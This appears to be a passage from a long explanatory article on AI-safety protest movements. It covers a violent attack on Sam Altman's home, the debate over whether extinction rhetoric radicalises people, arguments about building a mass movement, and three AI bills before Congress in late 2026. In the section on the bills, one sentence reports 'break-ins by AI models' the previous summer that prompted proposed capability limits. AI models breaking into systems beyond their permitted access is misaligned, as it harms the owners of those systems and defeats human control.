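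Advocates of a halt argue that only governments can stop AI, because a halt has to apply to every company in every country. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in *Time* in March 2023, calling for an international agreement to limit the computing power used to train AI. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike to enforce the agreement. Critics have quoted that line ever since as proof that he favours violence.

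He does favour the threat of force by states, and it is fair to object that his proposal risks war. But a treaty announces in advance what is forbidden and what will happen to violators, so anyone can stay safe by complying. Compliance can't protect an engineer from private attackers, since any of them may choose a new target or grievance. A government that fears unpredictable attacks also has little reason to sign a treaty.

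A harder objection is that condemning violence only on practical grounds is too weak. Telling people that murder would not work implies that it would be acceptable if it did, and a desperate person may believe it would work, especially after concluding that every lawful method has failed.

Advocates reply that they also think violence is wrong in itself. PauseAI wrote that everyone deserves to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had "no place in the conversation about the future of AI". They see the practical argument as an extra reason, useful mainly for people unpersuaded by the moral one.

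Yudkowsky's old warning about self-serving reasoning also applies here, since anyone who feels certain that killing is justified is probably mistaken. This is still a practical argument, but a stronger one than a forecast about a particular attack. Advocates would do best to state the moral rule first and without conditions, because a listener who hears only about tactics may think it is an open question whether killing is justified.

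Other critics blame the language of the warnings. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. She cited Yudkowsky's repeated claims that extinction is imminent and a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to grasp how little time may be left. She considered the lockdown at OpenAI's offices in November 2025 a clear warning sign.

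Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies violent opposition to technology, warned against treating groups that want regulation or a pause as extremists. He also thought ignoring people's concerns could make some of them more extreme, as he believes happened with the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century.

Very few people who fear extinction become violent. YouGov found in June 2025 that 43% of American adults, about 110 million people, were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Most of them were presumably much less convinced than Yudkowsky, but with so many people concerned, it is hard to claim that the belief usually leads to violence. Weiss-Blatt could still be right about the rare cases. If one in ten million of them attacked someone, there would be about 11 attacks, and a campaign that frightens more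 people could lead to more.

That risk is a reason to describe the danger accurately and to tell people what they can lawfully do about it. Almost any serious warning could reach an unstable listener, so the risk does not justify hiding a danger that the speaker believes is real. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, as his lawyers say, a calmer message or a better argument against violence might not have changed what he did.

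PauseAI argues that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would be alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said much the same after the attack. The argument is plausible, but this case does not strongly support it, because Moreno-Gama had been on a peaceful group's server for two years and had never joined in any of its campaigns.

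### Security, press coverage and public opinion

Companies became more cautious after these threats. During the alarm over Kirchner, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had advised employees to remove their badges when leaving the building and not to wear clothes with the company's logo. Its security team also told them Kirchner had visited the company's offices before, which suggests it kept some record of protesters. AI companies say little in public about how closely they watch activists, so it is hard to tell how common such monitoring is.

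Hours after the attack on his home, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their child, hoping it would deter the next attacker. He wrote that anxiety about AI was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

Reporters also looked more closely at the groups. Elmore had been travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and when she landed she faced questions about a man she had never worked with. Some Stop AI members worried that people would connect them with the attack. Both groups had condemned it, but each still had to explain any past contact with the suspect.

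No good measure exists of how this affected public support. Stanford University's AI Index, published three days after the attack, found that most people thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks but that nervousness was growing. Its surveys took place too early to capture any reaction. Polls on worry about AI are also a poor guide to opinions of the protesters, because experiments on other movements have found that people can dislike activists without changing their minds about the cause.

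### Should campaigners build a mass movement?

Until recently, most AI safety advocates worked inside companies, governments and think tanks. Social Change Lab, the research group that surveyed the British public around the M25 protest, thinks they have relied too much on this approach. It concluded that most advocacy has been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy", as quoted in Transformer.

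One argument for a mass movement is that AI companies have far more money and better access to officials than the people who want to restrain them, so the companies are likely to win at private persuasion. Voters can give politicians a reason to act that expert briefings can't. Social Change Lab also thinks unpopular protesters can help more moderate groups, and cites Insulate Britain as an example.

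Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about the politics of AI, argued the opposite in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). He thinks advocates could not control a popular movement once they had started one. Its members would bring other complaints about AI and press for cruder policies, and opponents would judge the experts by the movement's most extreme supporters. AI safety might also become identified with one political party, and then lose whenever that party lost.

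The protests in San Francisco and New York on the day of Anthropic's share sale give Leicht some support. One crowd was worried about extinction and the other about pensions, but news readers could easily take them for a single campaign. A coalition like that is larger, but it may end up demanding rules on share sales or military contracts that do nothing about dangerous models. The response to the attack on Altman's home also supports Leicht's fear of guilt by association, since PauseAI had to answer for someone who had only posted on its server.

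Yet keeping the movement small would not have prevented that. Moreno-Gama did not need a movement's permission. People will be frightened whether or not PauseAI recruits them, because books, films and company executives' own statements have already spread the idea of extinction widely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the trailer for one documentary on the subject had 5.8 million views on YouTube.

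The better choice also depends on the kind of movement that campaigners would build. An organisation with vetted volunteers, lawful methods and one clear demand avoids some of the dangers Leicht describes, though it will grow more slowly than an open network. The experiments on radical flanks give such an organisation little reason to add blockades.

Mass movements usually take years to grow, so if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, new groups may be too late unless they can win over existing ones, such as unions and churches. Slow work inside institutions could also be too late.

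### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act does not set binding federal safety standards.
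- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow.

The proposals to limit the growth of capabilities followed the summer's break-ins by AI models, which gave lawmakers an obvious reason to act even without protesters blocking doors. The limits are close to what the protesters outside Anthropic wanted, so activists may want to claim some credit. Protesters may have influenced some lawmakers, particularly through ordinary lobbying like PauseAI US's meetings in April, but that would be a success for lawful persuasion, not disruption.

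Opponents of protest have no better evidence that it has held these proposals back. The SAFE AI Act has almost no Republican support, and most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, but AI companies' lobbying and the party's general dislike of regulation could explain this even if Stop AI had no effect. To assign credit or blame, researchers would need to know what the sponsors and their staff were thinking when they wrote the bills, and whether the protests changed any votes in Congress, which has not yet voted on the bills.
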